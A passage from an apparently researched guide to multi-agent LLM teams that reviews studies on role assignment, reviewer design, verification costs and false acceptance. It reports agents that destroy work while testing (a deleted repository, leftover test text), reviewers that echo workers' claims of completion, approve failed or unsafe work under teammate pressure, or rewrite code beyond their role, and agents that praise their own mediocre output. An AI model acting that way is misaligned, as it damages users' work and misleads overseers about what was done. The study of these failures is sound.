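When the pool changed to new workers, Conductor, which had learned to pick particular workers, lost almost all of its advantage over a single agent, while DeOrch kept most of its advantage.

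The last row is more useful to anyone with a limited budget. With one worker per subtask, the system scored within about a point of the full version while making less than a third as many worker calls, so nearly all the benefit came from the trained planner's split of the task. The worker-call column doesn't count the planner's own work, and a planner that learns from right and wrong final answers may learn to do some of the solving while it writes the subtasks. Training was still essential, since the same planner without it scored 38.3, slightly worse than one worker alone.

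The matcher added little. In a separate test, the workers it picked succeeded 70.24% of the time, compared with 68.33% for always using the single best worker. On kinds of task that the probes did not cover, the figures were 75.45% and 75.26%. Picking the best worker for each task would have given 87.17%, so the workers differ in which tasks they can solve, but the matcher rarely predicts these differences.

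### Which model in which role

In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested which model should fill which role in a simpler set-up than a full hierarchical team. A planner writes a plan, a reviewer checks it in some versions, and a worker carries it out with tools.

On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require many different tools, the best team used GLM-5.1 to plan, GPT-5.4 to review the plan and MiniMax-M2.7 to do the work. It scored 83.8% at $0.039 per task. The best team of two, with GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7, scored 80.4%. When one of the three models filled all three roles, the score was between 68.7% and 72.4%. Jiang and colleagues tried several trios and the winner was the best of them, so its 3.4-point lead over the pair is probably slightly inflated. Its lead of about 11 points over the best single-model team is harder to attribute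 to luck.

When two models are paired, which one plans and which one carries out the plan can matter more than the choice of models. On software faults, GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7 did 44 points better than Jiang and colleagues would expect from a mixture of the two single-model teams at the same cost. With the roles reversed, the pair did 8.1 points worse than expected.

To find out which role deserves the better model, they ran four combinations of a weak and a strong model. These are the scores on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings:

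| | Worker: Qwen3.5-4B | Worker: Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Planner: Qwen3.5-4B | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| Planner: Qwen3.5-27B | 20.0% | 57.3% |

Upgrading the worker added 31.3 points with the small planner and 37.3 with the large one, an average of 34.3. Upgrading the planner lowered the score by 8.7 points with the small worker and 2.7 with the large one, an average of 5.7, so all the money is better spent on the worker here. On MedAgentBench, where the main difficulty is choosing the right query to a medical records system, upgrading the planner added 29.0 points and upgrading the worker added 3.0. The models in this study are some generations old, but anyone can repeat the four runs with current ones.

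The worker also accounts for most of the cost. It read about 200 times as many tokens as the planner wrote, mostly tool results, and cost a median of six times as much as the planner. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the planner and the open model Qwen3.5-27B as the worker, the team scored 80.6% on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, at a twelfth of the cost of using Claude in both roles.

Mixing models does not by itself improve a team. In an ablation in *Learning What to Retain*, choosing each agent's model at random cut accuracy on hard arithmetic problems from 70.55% to 56.53%, while choosing roles at random cut it only to 68.37%. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that an automatically designed mixture of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 85.5 on a reading test, while a team using only Haiku scored 87.5.

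### What a role label adds when every worker is the same model

The same paper proves that if a team runs on one model and its tools behave predictably, a single agent given the same instructions and history at each step produces the same distribution of transcripts as the team. Separate workers can therefore differ from one agent only through the text and tools they are given. With GPT-4o mini, one agent that played all the roles in turn matched the team on most of six benchmarks and usually cost less, although for one of the two designs it scored 3.7 points lower on questions that require combining several documents.

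A role label is a small part of that text, and *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about its effect. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, found that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details in a persona could lower scores by almost 30 points. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a minimal one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small model correctly gave the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but got it wrong when the prompt made it a mathematics expert. Personas did improve tone and format, and a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of harmful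 requests that models refused on one test from 53.2% to 70.9%. So a persona may help a worker that writes the final letter but hurt one that looks up facts.

Giving workers different personas doesn't seem to make them usefully different either. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) drew groups of ten from a set of 20 personas and found no relation between a group's diversity and its performance (p = 0.403). *Multi-Agent Relay Thinking* (2026) had one model play a proponent, an opponent and a mediator on 500 questions about images. The three models tested this way scored 64.8%, 68.0% and 70.2%, and a system that combined the three models scored 72.4%. Using different models seems to help more than giving one model different roles, although the combined system beat the best single model by only 11 questions.

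The most direct test of role prompts is in *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). It compared a team of a planner, a worker and a reviewer, all on the same model, with a team whose three agents shared one identical prompt. The number of agents, their speaking order and the budget stayed the same. Without roles, the division of labour mostly disappeared, and each agent tended to give its own answer to the whole problem. The accuracy of the team's first answer did not fall on either competition mathematics or science problems. After a wrong first answer, the team without roles recovered more often in all five combinations of model and benchmark, because the reviewer in the other team often refused to submit anything and so received less feedback. Any of the three agents could attempt these problems alone, so the result may not apply to teams whose members need different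 tools.

A builder doesn't always have to assign the roles. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) ran 25,000 simulated tasks and found that agents that spoke in a fixed order and chose their own roles did 14% better than a centrally coordinated team. With weaker models, a rigid structure worked better.

Orogat and colleagues compared ways of specialising an agent and found gains over no role ranging from roughly zero to 58 points of F1, a score that penalises both missed and wrong items. Professional titles were at the bottom of that range, and the large gains came from procedures that constrained how the agent worked. The prompt for subtask B could therefore drop the line that makes the worker a leading transport economist, but it should keep the instruction to reject any figure from a trial without heating.

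## Setting up the reviewer

The builder needs to know whether a worker's subtask is right before anything else depends on it. The simplest check is to have the worker criticise itself, and two methods from 2023 reported gains from doing so. In *Self-Refine* (2023), one model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it until it meets a stopping condition. In *Reflexion* (2023), an agent writes down why an attempt failed and reads the note before it tries again, which raised its success on simulated household tasks by 22 points over 12 rounds. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of these gains had relied on outside help. Reflexion, for example, had used the correct answers to decide when the agent should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the model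 had to judge its own answers, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. Self-Refine had gained on a writing test because its first prompt left out requirements that the feedback prompt spelled out. With a complete first prompt, one call scored 81.8 and the seven-call loop scored 75.1.

Those models are old, and they had no tools to check their answers with. An agent that can run its own work might do better.

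### Seventeen ways to check one agent's work

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested this in October 2026. They compared 17 designs on seven coding models, using selected tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified and three attempts per task. One agent did all the work, without a builder, so the results apply to a worker and its reviewer but not to a review of how a whole team cooperated. The designs fall into four layers:

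- *Initial instructions* tell the agent at the start to run its work and read the output.
- *Reminders* repeat this after the agent edits a file.
- *Completion gates* stop the agent when it tries to finish and ask it to check again. The harshest ones tell it that an automated check has found the task incomplete, although no check has taken place.
- *Independent review* brings in a separate model, which Zhang and colleagues call a critic. It starts with a fresh context and can run its own tests in the live sandbox, the isolated computer where the agent did the work. If it objects, the agent gets its findings and revises.

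| Layer | Designs | Gain on Terminal-Bench, points | Cost relative to no checking | Gain on SWE-bench, points | Cost relative to no checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03 to 1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Reminders | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90 to 1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Completion gates | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | 1.60 to 1.76 for the harshest | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.56 for the harshest |
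| Independent review | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13 to 1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

Without any checking, the agents solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. On SWE-bench, the best gate nearly matched the best reviewer, but it cost about one and a half times as much as no checking, while the reviewer added almost nothing to the cost. With a gate, the expensive agent has to do the checking. The typical agent took 12 to 19 more steps after a false rejection from a gate, compared with four to six after a request to reread its changes. The reviewer ran on Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs a sixth as much per token read as the most expensive workers in the study.

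Gates also damaged good work. Kimi-K2.7-Code had to set up a server that publishes two versions of a web page. After a gate prompted it to check again, it pushed test text to both versions and left it there, and it failed a task it had passed without the gate.

I trust the overall gain from independent review more than the ranking of the four review designs. Zhang and colleagues describe 31 Terminal-Bench tasks, but most of the scores are consistent with 28. With three attempts at each task, random variation between runs alone gives a seven-model average a standard error of up to three points. All four designs beat the baseline on both benchmarks, but their Terminal-Bench scores, 62.0% to 64.6%, are too close to rank. Much of the SWE-bench gain comes from one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which improved by 14 to 21 points. Without it, the average gains would be about two to five points.

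### When to review

A team can review the plan, the work in progress or the finished result. In *HeurekaBench*, Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026) compared a reviewer that reads the first plan with one that reads the finished analysis. They gave an agent 50 open-ended research questions about biological data sets. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the reported scores are averages over three runs.

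| Model | No reviewer | Reviewer after the first plan | Reviewer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.08 | 1.92 | 2.40 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 1.85 | 1.56 | 1.73 |

Panigrahi and colleagues conclude that criticism at the end can repair weak answers and criticism at the start can disrupt the agent's reasoning. For GPT-OSS, the 30 answers that scored lowest without a reviewer improved from 1.32 to 1.91 when one was added at the end. Qwen's weak answers also improved, from 1.20 to 1.48, but its better ones got worse.

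Luck explains part of this pattern, since answers that scored badly by chance tend to do better on a second run. The weak answers improved with the reviewer that read the plan, from 1.32 to 1.62 and from 1.20 to 1.35, although that reviewer lowered both models' averages. The averages are therefore safer evidence, and review at the end raised them for one of the two models. The gain of up to 22% in the paper's abstract comes from a single run; averaged over three runs, the gain is 15%.

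Reviewing a plan isn't always harmful, since the best team in Jiang and colleagues' study included a plan reviewer. Anthropic describes another kind of early review in a team that builds web applications. Before each stage, the worker proposes what it will build and how to test it, and the reviewer questions the proposal until they agree. One stage had 27 test criteria. The agreement settles what counts as finished and leaves the worker free to choose its method.

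The same team originally reviewed every stage. When Anthropic moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to the stronger Opus 4.6, it removed the stages and kept one review at the end. The engineer who built the team concluded that a reviewer is worth its cost only on tasks beyond what the model does reliably alone. This conclusion rests on one person's reading of a few runs, but it agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that strong agents gain less from help.

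Interrupting an agent in the middle of a task is riskier. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict from an unfinished run whether it would fail. The predictions were good, with an AUROC of 0.94 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When the model predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The effect on the success rate is

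change = p × r − (1 − p) × d

where p is the share of tasks the agent fails by itself, r the share of those failures that the interruptions rescue, and d the share of successes that they ruin. In a pilot with simulated household tasks, p was 0.89, r was 0.12 and d was 0.56. The formula gives 0.107 − 0.062, a gain of about 4.5 points. An agent with the same r and d that succeeded half the time would lose 22 points.

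On the full set of 202 household tasks, the largest significant gain was 2.8 points. On questions that require combining several documents, one agent succeeded 64% of the time without interruptions, and every version of the interruptions cut that rate by at least 25 points. Vasudev and colleagues suggest running 50 pilot tasks with and without the reviewer to estimate r and d before deployment. Their interruptions contained a prediction of failure but no evidence of a particular fault, so a reviewer that can show the agent a failed test may do less damage.

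In a hierarchical team, "the end" should mean the end of each subtask that other subtasks depend on. In the bus example, the charger search (D) depends on the choice of bus (C), so the builder should have C reviewed before D starts, but doesn't need to interrupt the worker on C halfway.

### Who reviews

Anthropic found that agents confidently praise their own work, even when it is plainly mediocre. A separate reviewer was lenient too, but the engineer found it much easier to make the reviewer sceptical than to make the worker self-critical. At first the reviewer would find a real fault, then reason that it was minor and approve the work. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds of this before the grading was reasonable.

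Starting a fresh session is an easy way to separate the two roles. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argued that a model reviews better when it sees only the finished work, without the conversation that produced it. The same author, Song (not the Song of Captain Agent), later retested the idea in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). The test used 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6 and each containing five planted errors. After Song excluded one run whose records might not have been real model output, the fresh session scored an F1 of 28.6%, against 27.1% for the session that had written the work, a difference that chance could explain.

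Those same-model reviewers mainly read the work. The small gain suggests that a fresh context explains little of the improvement in Zhang and colleagues' study, where the reviewer could also run the work.

Song also tested reviewers from other developers. GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than a fresh session of Opus 4.6, but the two found partly different errors. Together, one review by each found 56.7% of the 150 planted errors, while two reviews by Opus found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, did no better than Opus reviewing its own work.

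*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that checking by another model family often beats self-checking. But Zhang and colleagues' scores show no consistent advantage for a reviewer from another family. Their reviewer was a Qwen model, as were two of the seven workers. Averaged over the four review designs, the Qwen workers gained 12.6 points on Terminal-Bench and the other workers gained 5.7. On SWE-bench, the Qwen workers gained 2.6 and the others 6.5. A different model is a sensible choice if it is about as capable, but I would prioritise a reviewer that can test the work.

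### What the reviewer sees and what it may do

One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks was to rewrite a COBOL program in Python so that both versions produce identical files. The program reads a transaction and updates account balances. Qwen3.7-Max tested its Python version with a valid transaction and an invalid one, saw that the outputs matched and declared the task complete.

The reviewer tried a truncated transaction whose amount had three digits instead of the required ten. Both programs apparently read the amount as two billion, which pushed the buyer's balance far below zero. The Python version wrote −1999998820, but the COBOL version wrote 1999998820 because its field has no room for a sign. The Python file was therefore 103 bytes long and the COBOL file 102. The agent used this example to reproduce the error, correct the formatting and pass the benchmark's tests, which the same model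 failed without a reviewer.

The agent's transcript contained no sign of the error, because the agent had never tried a short transaction. A reviewer that only read the transcript would have seen two successful tests and a reasonable conclusion. To find the fault, a reviewer had to run a case that the agent had not thought of. Captain Agent's reviewer could not have done so, because it has a transcript but no tools.

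A comparison in *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop software, supports the same conclusion. People judged 120 finished tasks. A program that inspected the state of the applications matched their judgments on 113, while a language model that reviewed the agent's actions and selected screenshots matched them on 95. Writing such a program takes work for each kind of task, so this method suits tasks that recur.

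Tests are less obvious when the work is research, but the same rule applies. The reviewer should open the cited source, look for the number and recalculate anything the worker derived from it.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much the reviewer could read. In two designs it received the task and the agent's changes, and in the other two it also received the whole transcript. On Terminal-Bench, the gains were 8.4 and 9.5 points with the transcript and 5.9 and 6.9 without it. The transcript made no clear difference on SWE-bench, and it raised the reviewer's cost by 29% to 43%. In another test, experts compared games, charts and other visual work with versions made without checking. Their net preference, the share of wins minus the share of losses, was 21.2 points for work reviewed from the changes and 13.2 for work reviewed with the transcript. When the reviewer had to look at the rendered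 result, net preference rose to 23.8 points without the transcript and 21.6 with it.

Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the reviewer the task and the changes by default. I agree when the reviewer is judging an answer, and I would also give it the user's original request, in case the brief left out one of the conditions.

The reviewer should be able to test everything without changing the work it reviews. In the study, the reviewer's instructions barred it from editing, moving or deleting the agent's files, and it could write test programs only in a temporary folder. These limits matter because testing can damage the work. Qwen3.7-Max, told at the start to verify what it built, deleted a code repository to prepare another test, lost a setting that the repository contained and failed the task.

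The instructions also warn the reviewer not to rely on a weak test that a wrong answer would pass too, such as checking that a file exists, and not to repeat the worker's own mistake. If it can't run the decisive test, it must write "unverified" and explain why.

In the standard version of this design, the agent's revision goes through without another review, so a bad revision can reach the user. In a team, the builder could at least require a second review whenever the first one finds a serious fault.

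### Reviewers with their own supervisor

Several reviewers can each check one quality, but then somebody has to combine their comments. Wang, Moriyama and colleagues (2025), in *Talk Structurally, Act Hierarchically*, point out that a builder with many comments to read may overlook some or give too much weight to the order in which they arrive. Their system, TalkHier, therefore has a supervisor for the reviewers:

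1. A generator writes a first answer.
2. The builder hands the review to the evaluation supervisor, which gives each reviewer one criterion.
3. The reviewers report to the supervisor, which summarises their comments for the builder.
4. The builder accepts the answer if the summary meets a threshold. Otherwise, another agent revises the answer and the review starts again, up to a set number of rounds.

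The threshold is only a phrase such as "ensuring correctness", so in practice the builder uses its own judgement. Wang and colleagues tested the system on multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o in every role, and then removed parts of it. The figures in the last column are approximate and calculated from the percentages.

| Version | Moral scenarios | College physics | Machine learning | Average | Right, of 1,108 |
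|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83.80% | 93.14% | 84.68% | 87.21% | 939 |
| No evaluation supervisor | 83.57% | 87.25% | 74.77% | 81.86% | 920 |
| No reviewers at all | 73.54% | 80.34% | 74.56% | 76.15% | 823 |

Counted by question, the reviewers added about 97 right answers and the supervisor another 19, which is 1.7 points. Averaged across the three subjects, the supervisor's gain was more than five points, about as much as the reviewers'. That average gives each subject equal weight, although 895 of the questions are moral scenarios, and almost all of the supervisor's gain came from the two small subjects. The evidence supports using reviewers, and adding a supervisor may help on technical questions. The whole arrangement used about 48,000 tokens, or $0.17, on each moral scenario.

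A second layer can also audit the first reviewer's evidence. In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that judges recordings of agents operating phones and computers. One agent picks the steps that matter, such as "the photo was taken", and another checks each step against the screens before and after it. A third looks for steps that the first two missed or passed too easily, and can send them back to work. A fourth then gives the verdict. Averaged over eight models, the system judged 81.6% of 1,409 recordings correctly, compared with 73.9% for a judge that saw only the last two screens. Li and colleagues built the system to score training runs, where approving a failure teaches the agent to repeat it, so the extra calls are easier to justify there than for a routine subtask.

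### How many reviews to buy

Zhang and colleagues tried using more reviewers and more rounds of review on Terminal-Bench. With several reviewers, the work goes back to the agent if any of them objects, and the agent receives all their comments at once. With several rounds, one reviewer checks the work again after each revision.

| Reviewers | Rounds, at most | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
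| 1 | 1 | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| 2 | 1 | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| 1 | 2 | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| 4 | 1 | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| 1 | 4 | 66.1% | $0.77 |

The first review is the best value. It raised the score by 5.9 points and, if it raised costs by the 13% to 25% reported for such designs, cost between five and nine cents per attempt, or roughly $1 to $1.60 per extra task solved. Going from one reviewer to four added 3.1 points for 15 cents, or nearly $5 per extra task. Using four rounds instead of four reviewers cost another 15 cents and added only 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

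Extra rounds cost more because the worker, which usually runs on the more expensive model, has to work again each time. They also don't help every worker. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%.

The money spent on a reviewer could instead pay for more attempts at the task. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers to school mathematics problems over two rounds. This took nine responses per problem and scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%. Voting needs answers that a program can compare, so it would work for the payback period of the buses but not for the report that explains it.

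### A specimen review report

Zhang and colleagues' reviewer returns a verdict, feedback for the worker, and a checklist that lists each requirement, whether the work meets it, and the test that shows this. The invented report below adds a few fields that a builder would need. It covers subtask B, the electricity cost per kilometre of a full-size electric bus. The brief required summer and winter figures from two fleets. The worker found two fleets and priced their electricity at the council's rate of €0.25 per kilowatt-hour (kWh).

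| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Work reviewed | Subtask B, first version |
| Material seen | The user's request, the brief, the worker's answer and both fleets' published reports. The reviewer did not read the worker's transcript |
| Verdict | Not done |
| Fault | The winter figure for Fleet 2 leaves out heating |
| Feedback to the worker | Find a winter figure that includes heating, either for Fleet 2 or for another fleet in a hilly town. If none exists, say so and report Fleet 1 alone |
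| Keep unchanged | Both summer figures and the winter figure for Fleet 1 |
| Message to the builder | Hold subtask E, the yearly saving. The brief did not say that winter figures must include heating, so add this before the worker continues |

The checklist supports the verdict. A weight of 3 marks a requirement that the subtask can't do without.

| Requirement | Weight | Result | What the reviewer did and found |
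|---|---|---|---|
| Summer cost from two fleets | 3 | Met | Recalculated from the reports: 1.40 kWh × €0.25 = €0.35 for Fleet 1, and 1.36 × €0.25 = €0.34 for Fleet 2 |
| Winter cost from two fleets | 3 | Not met | Fleet 1: 2.00 × €0.25 = €0.50, with electric heating. Fleet 2: 1.56 × €0.25 = €0.39, but its report says that a diesel burner heats the buses |
| Same unit as subtask A | 3 | Met | All four figures are in euros per kilometre |
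| Fleets in hilly towns if possible | 2 | Unverified | Fleet 1's report gives the gradients of its routes. Fleet 2's report does not, and two searches found nothing |

The worker's arithmetic was correct, so a reviewer that only recalculated the figures would have approved the answer. The result column needs "unverified" as a third option because, without it, the reviewer would have to guess about Fleet 2's hills. The message to the builder is separate from the feedback because the worker can replace a figure but can't correct its own brief. If the builder left the brief unchanged, the next worker could choose another fleet with diesel heaters and treat the brief as satisfied.

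## Wrong verdicts and ignored criticism

In the specimen report, the reviewer noticed that a winter figure left out heating, and the worker could then look for a better one. Either step can fail. The reviewer can give a wrong verdict, or it can be right and the team can deliver the old answer anyway. Three rates describe these failures:

- *False acceptance* is the share of wrong work that the reviewer approves.
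- *False rejection* is the share of right work that it rejects.
- *Uptake* is the share of its correct criticisms that change what the team carries forward.

A reviewer that approves everything never rejects right work, so the first two rates mean little separately.

### Reviewers that approved half of the failed work

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count of wrong verdicts. Its lead researcher also led the study of the five arrangements. The benchmark has 851 task templates, most of them based on real bug reports. A planner reads the full requirements but can't touch the files. A worker edits files and runs commands but sees only a short brief and whatever the planner sends. A reviewer reads the requirements and the worker's files and test logs, then passes or fails the work, but it can't run commands to test anything itself. Each agent runs in its own container,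 with access permissions that keep it to its role.

A script then grades the submission, which passes only if every check succeeds. To compare reviewers, Kim and colleagues assigned three cheap models to the three roles in all 27 combinations and ran each combination three times on 25 tasks. Of the 2,025 runs, 1,083 produced a verdict.

| Reviewer | Failed work it approved | Right work it rejected |
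|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 157 of 432 (36.3%) | 4 of 121 (3.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140 of 233 (60.1%) | 0 of 98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87 of 113 (77.0%) | 16 of 86 (18.6%) |
| All three | 384 of 778 (49.4%) | 20 of 305 (6.6%) |

A user sees the verdict without knowing whether the work is correct. Of the 669 submissions that these reviewers approved, 285 (43%) were correct. Of the 414 they rejected, 394 (95%) were wrong. On these tasks a rejection was nearly always worth acting on, but an approval gave little assurance that the work was correct.

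The other 942 runs ended without a verdict because of time limits, software errors or a reviewer that never finished. If all of them count as bad work that the reviewer stopped, the false acceptance rate falls to 384 of 1,720, or 22.3%. This lower rate is appropriate for a team that releases work only after explicit approval, but the 49.4% rate is the one that shows how far to trust an approval. Some of the approvals counted as false may have been correct, because the grading scripts also have faults. On tasks whose graders passed an audit, the rate was 38.7%.

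Kim and colleagues examined the 384 wrong approvals and described three recurring faults. In an *optimistic* verdict, the reviewer approves without opening the worker's evidence, which Haiku 4.5 did most often. In an *echo* verdict, the reviewer repeats the worker's claim to have finished, which was Gemini 3 Flash's usual fault. In a *rewriting* failure, the reviewer tries to edit the work instead of judging it.

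People did no better in a small trial under the same rules. In 11 sessions with three people each, the human reviewer approved the work every time, but no submission passed every check. The regrading couldn't fully reproduce one of the tests, so some submissions may actually have passed, but several were clearly unfinished.

Teammates can also make a reviewer more lenient. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), which tested much newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 approved an unsafe request in a software task in 18 of 81 runs when one teammate backed it, and in 35 of 81 when four did. GPT-6 Astra approved none in 144 runs, so the weakness depends on the model. In a separate code-review task, all five frontier models reported a deletion from a log in every run with one teammate. With sixteen teammates, the two Claude models gave more false all-clears than with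 four or eight. It is safer not to show a reviewer how many agents already consider the work finished.

### Whether the reviewer hurt the team

Kim and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Flash in every role on 155 tasks and scored each submission by the share of checks it passed. Removing the reviewer raised the mean score by 5.5 points. In one logged task, fixing a bug in the Django web framework, the reviewer asked for a needless safeguard. The worker over-corrected and broke a test, so the full team scored 0.25, compared with 0.33 for the team without a reviewer.

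That result comes from one model, the one with the worst record of false acceptance. On a set of 90 tasks, 75 of them from the same pool of 155, Kim and colleagues tested 13 models. The reviewer raised the pass rate for seven of them, lowered it for five and made no difference for one. These are six of the 13, with pass rates in per cent:

| Model in every role | One agent, full requirements | One agent, brief only | Team without reviewer | Full team |
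|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.8 | 22.2 | 25.6 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8 | 27.8 | 6.7 | 27.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2 | 31.1 | 1.1 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 35.6 | 34.4 | 27.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 25.6 |

Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 seem to gain more than 20 points from a reviewer, but something in the test set-up probably held down their scores in some conditions. As single agents, both did far better with only the brief than with the full requirements, which makes no sense if the scores reflect ability. So neither the 5.5-point loss nor these gains are a good guide to a reviewer's general effect.

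The full team's average gain of 0.5 points, which is not significant, combines gains on hard tasks with losses on easier ones. Kim and colleagues sorted the 155 tasks into five groups by the single agent's score. The full team gained 15.7 points in the lowest group and 8.8 in the next, but lost between 6.8 and 10.1 in the other three. Kim and colleagues attribute the gains to planning, which helps an agent that has made no progress, and the losses to reviewers that disturb work that is nearly right. Luck must account for part of the pattern, as it does for the 45% threshold. Sorting the tasks by one set of runs and measuring the gain on another would remove the effect of luck.

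### Roles that only a prompt enforces

Most teams assign roles in the system message and give every agent the same tools. Kim and colleagues compared this approach with enforced permissions on 25 tasks, using models from three developers. The pass rate was 42.7% with prompts alone and 40.5% with permissions, a difference that chance could easily explain. But reviewers tried to edit the worker's code 256 times with prompts alone and 72 times with permissions.

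Pass rates don't show these takeovers. When a reviewer rewrites the code and then approves it, the user receives approved code that nobody has independently reviewed. An experiment that credits such a team's score to review may be measuring the effect of a second worker. Permissions don't entirely stop agents from leaving their roles, since cases of the worker doing its own planning rose from 261 to 416. A team that wants to know whether its reviewer is actually reviewing should log every attempt to edit the work, including refused attempts.

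### What happens after a rejection

A rejection helps only if the revision that follows is better than the original. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) tracked what happened after each rejection in a pilot with 100 olympiad mathematics problems with single-number answers. The worker, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted each problem once and got 52 right. Three reviewers then judged the same 100 solutions without seeing the correct answers. After a rejection, the worker received the criticism and revised once. Because the solutions were identical, differences between reviewers can't come from the worker's luck on the first attempt.

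The first reviewer was the worker's own model. The second was gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized model from another developer, and the third was Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of these problems.

| Outcome of a rejection | Own model | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair (wrong to right) | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Damage (right to wrong) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| No change, answer was wrong | 9 | 3 | 2 |
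| No change, answer was right | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Miscorrection (wrong to another wrong answer) | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| All rejections | 59 | 28 | 2 |
| Final answers right, of 100 | 58 | 64 | 52 |

The gain of 12 answers from review by gpt-oss-20b is statistically significant (p = 0.0005). The gain of 6 from self-review could be chance (p = 0.146), and so could the six-answer gap between the two reviewers (p = 0.238).

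Self-review rejected 41 of the 48 wrong answers, while gpt-oss-20b rejected 27. But self-review also rejected 18 of the 52 right answers, and gpt-oss-20b rejected only one. In one case, the worker correctly answered 17, then changed its answer to 7 after its own model cited a theorem about circles and judged the reasoning flawed.

The worker kept its answer after 15 of those 18 false rejections and switched to a wrong answer after the other three. If it had switched to a wrong answer all 18 times, self-review would have finished with 43 right answers, fewer than with no review. The damage in the table is therefore low more because the worker ignored false rejections than because the reviewer made few of them. The same reviewer could be harmful with a worker that accepted its verdicts more often.

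Llama-3.1-8B approved nearly everything, changed no final answers and doubled token use. It praised one solution in fluent detail for reaching 6, when the right answer was 133.

Tanveer concludes that a reviewer's capability mainly determines which answers it rejects. But the pilot can't separate capability from model family, because the three reviewers came from three developers and each had a different strength. It also has no control in which the worker tries again without criticism, so some of the repairs may come from the second attempt alone. Both useful reviewers used roughly 24,000 to 26,000 tokens per extra right answer.

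### Revisions that end wrong

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) mainly measures miscorrection. There was no separate reviewer; either three copies of a model debated for five rounds, or one agent reviewed its own answer once. The study tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on mathematics and science questions and recorded every time an agent changed its answer. In all 14 combinations with enough data, between 53% and 94% of the new answers were wrong. How often agents changed their answers varied much more, from 1.3% to 21% in the debates.

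More agents or rounds can raise accuracy even when most revisions end wrong, though Nilayam and colleagues infer otherwise. Changing one wrong answer to another uses tokens but leaves accuracy the same. Accuracy changes only when a wrong answer becomes right or a right answer becomes wrong. Of the 24 answers that changed after gpt-oss-20b's criticism in Tanveer's pilot, half ended wrong, but accuracy still rose by 12 points because none of the 24 had been right before. In the debates themselves, 84% of GPT-4.1's revisions on a hard mathematics competition ended wrong, while its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%.

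It is unclear how much damage the revisions did. Nilayam and colleagues state that fewer than 2% of revisions started from a right answer, but one of their own results contradicts this. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to graduate-level science questions, it made 126 revisions. About 43 ended right, yet accuracy fell by two points. Accuracy could have fallen only if roughly as many revisions, a third of the total or more, had changed a right answer to a wrong one. The range of 53% to 94% is therefore good evidence that revisions often fail, but it doesn't reliably show whether review helps overall.

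### A more precise reviewer and a worse result

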